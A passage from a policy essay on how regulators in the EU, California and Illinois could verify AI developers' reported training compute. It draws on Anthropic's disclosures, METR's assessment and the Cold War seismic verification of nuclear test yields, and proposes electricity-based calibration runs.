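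These powers over the provider are strong, but neither article covers its cloud company or electricity supplier. Neither article lets officials search a data centre, although EU competition law lets them search a company's offices. The Commission would have to ask the provider for its invoices and judge whether they were complete.

California has fewer ways to check a reported figure. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports don't include training compute. The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, could seek compute records in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect a developer.

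SB 53's whistleblower rules are also poorly suited to exposing misreported compute. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who schedules training runs might know that a reported compute total was wrong and still not qualify. California's older, general whistleblower law would help if the engineer reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law.

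*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while empowering government to verify what they claim. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says that California needs stronger capacity for evaluation and assessment. For training compute, the state receives no figure to verify, so it relies on trust alone. One of the report's authors now works for Anthropic, another works for the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to the project works for OpenAI. These affiliations show how few experts there are for California to hire, but they are no reason to dismiss the report.

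California has begun to build a supply of auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates voluntary, state-approved verification organisations, with criteria for approving them due by May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In November the Governor proposed requiring independent verification, but the legislature hasn't yet passed such a law.

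Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers. A company qualifies partly by exceeding 10^26 operations, so one that wrongly puts its largest model at 9 × 10^25 won't need the audit that might have found the mistake. Illinois could close this gap by requiring any company that trains large models and has more than $500 million in revenue to show an auditor its compute total. KPMG (2026) warns that federal policy could override some state AI laws, so the audits may also be challenged before they start.

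### What Anthropic has disclosed voluntarily

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own work and a plan to let outsiders check them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude, working under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outsider would want to see whether human experts gave similar ratings.

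The compute measurement is closest to what a regulator needs. In the example of the 10,000 chips, whether the model had crossed the threshold depended on how the developer had divided the chips' time between training, experiments and customers, so an outsider who could confirm that division could tell whether it had.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the published measurements. Evaluators who work inside the company for months can notice that a log is missing, which a visitor who sees only prepared documents probably can't. But they may also come to depend on the company's goodwill, as the auditors in Gujarat did, because Anthropic decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement.

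METR's recent assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of what such access can achieve. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free use of their models.

The access revealed a small difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement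 was accurate, and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers of only the public version would probably have assumed a figure well below 1.97.

Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential details that could help other developers move faster, which is a reason to withhold those details from the public but not from a regulator.

Voluntary disclosure can spread from one company to another. Kaplan wrote that he was publishing Anthropic's pretraining losses in response to OpenAI's decision to publish its own. But the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to take part, and those that do can choose what to publish and stop when the figures become embarrassing.

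### How the United States measured Soviet bombs

In the Cold War, the United States had to check a number that the Soviet Union had every reason to keep secret. Under the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, neither country could test a nuclear weapon underground with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. American seismologists estimated Soviet yields from the waves that reached distant recording stations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, gives the general formula:

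magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The magnitude measures the size of the seismic waves, and A and B come from explosions of known yield. Most of those explosions had taken place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, stood on cold, solid rock that transmits waves strongly, so a bomb of the same yield produced a magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 higher there.

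The United States classified its values for A and B, but if B were 0.8, seismologists who ignored a difference of 0.3 would estimate a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 360 kilotons. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that such errors had led to false accusations of cheating. The Reagan administration told Congress that year that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

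The Office of Technology Assessment checked the accusation by applying the same methods to Soviet and American tests. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method, and about as many American tests appeared to exceed it. The office concluded that the Soviet results were consistent with compliance.

Seismologists could improve their estimates by combining several kinds of wave, but to correct for the site they needed a measurement taken next to a bomb. One method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole parallel to the one holding the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the yield from the wave's speed. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold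 Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) says the success of these joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

In the study's figures, a "factor of 2" means that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100:

| Method | Uncertainty | Range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Methods in official use before 1988 | Factor of 2 | 75 to 300 |
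| Several kinds of seismic wave combined | Factor of 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| The same, after calibration at the test site | Factor of 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

Even the widest of these ranges gave a country little room to cheat, because it couldn't predict whether random error would make an estimate too high or too low. If the uncertainty is a factor of 2 and a country secretly tests at 225 kilotons, each test has about a 21% chance of producing an estimate above 300 kilotons. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one such estimate is about 90%. It is still about 22% for ten compliant tests at 150 kilotons, so a single high estimate isn't proof of cheating.

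Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in seismic monitoring and then treated it as a fatal flaw. Opponents of compute thresholds could easily do the same with the 30% margin, and a regulator that had measured its own errors would be better able to answer them.

### A calibration run for AI

The AI equivalent of the 1988 experiments would be a training run that auditors measured in full. They would read the logs and chip counters, meter the electricity, and work out how many operations the cluster performs per gigawatt-hour. They could then estimate the compute used in later runs on the same cluster from the electricity alone, without seeing the developer's code.

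Suppose the measured run takes 2 × 10^24 operations and 1.8 gigawatt-hours. A later run uses 10 gigawatt-hours, which implies about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but the developer reports 8 × 10^24. That gap would be unremarkable without calibration, but if repeated measurements had shown the method to be accurate within 15%, the regulator would have good reason to demand the logs.

Each type of cluster would need its own calibration, as each nuclear test site did. Google's chips differ from Nvidia's, and the same chip does more operations per gigawatt-hour with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Auditors would also have to repeat the calibration every year or two as hardware changes, whereas the rock under the test site in Kazakhstan stayed the same.

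The comparison is limited because a developer can choose its utilisation assumption and its reading of which operations count, whereas the Soviet Union couldn't choose how a seismic wave would scatter on its way to Norway. The resulting errors won't average out over many runs, because the developer can choose the lower figure every time. Calibration would therefore work best alongside fixed rules for what to count, which would leave the developer fewer choices.

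### What a verified figure leaves open

The test ban's yield limit was itself a proxy. Its supporters hoped to slow the development of nuclear weapons. Better seismology could show whether a test had stayed below 150 kilotons, but not how much the weapon designers had learned from it. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the test treaties then in place had not prevented either country from developing new types of warheads and bombs.

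If the Commission confirms from complete logs that training a model took 9 × 10^24 operations, it knows that the developer was right not to notify. Confirming the total doesn't show whether the model can break into a hospital's network, and a much more dangerous model could have the same total.

To find out whether 10^25 is still a sensible threshold, the Commission would have to test models on both sides of it and compare the results with the models' training compute. Verified compute totals would help a lot, because researchers currently rely on outside estimates for most closed models. The Commission could start with the providers that have already notified it, since its current powers let it request their logs and test their models.
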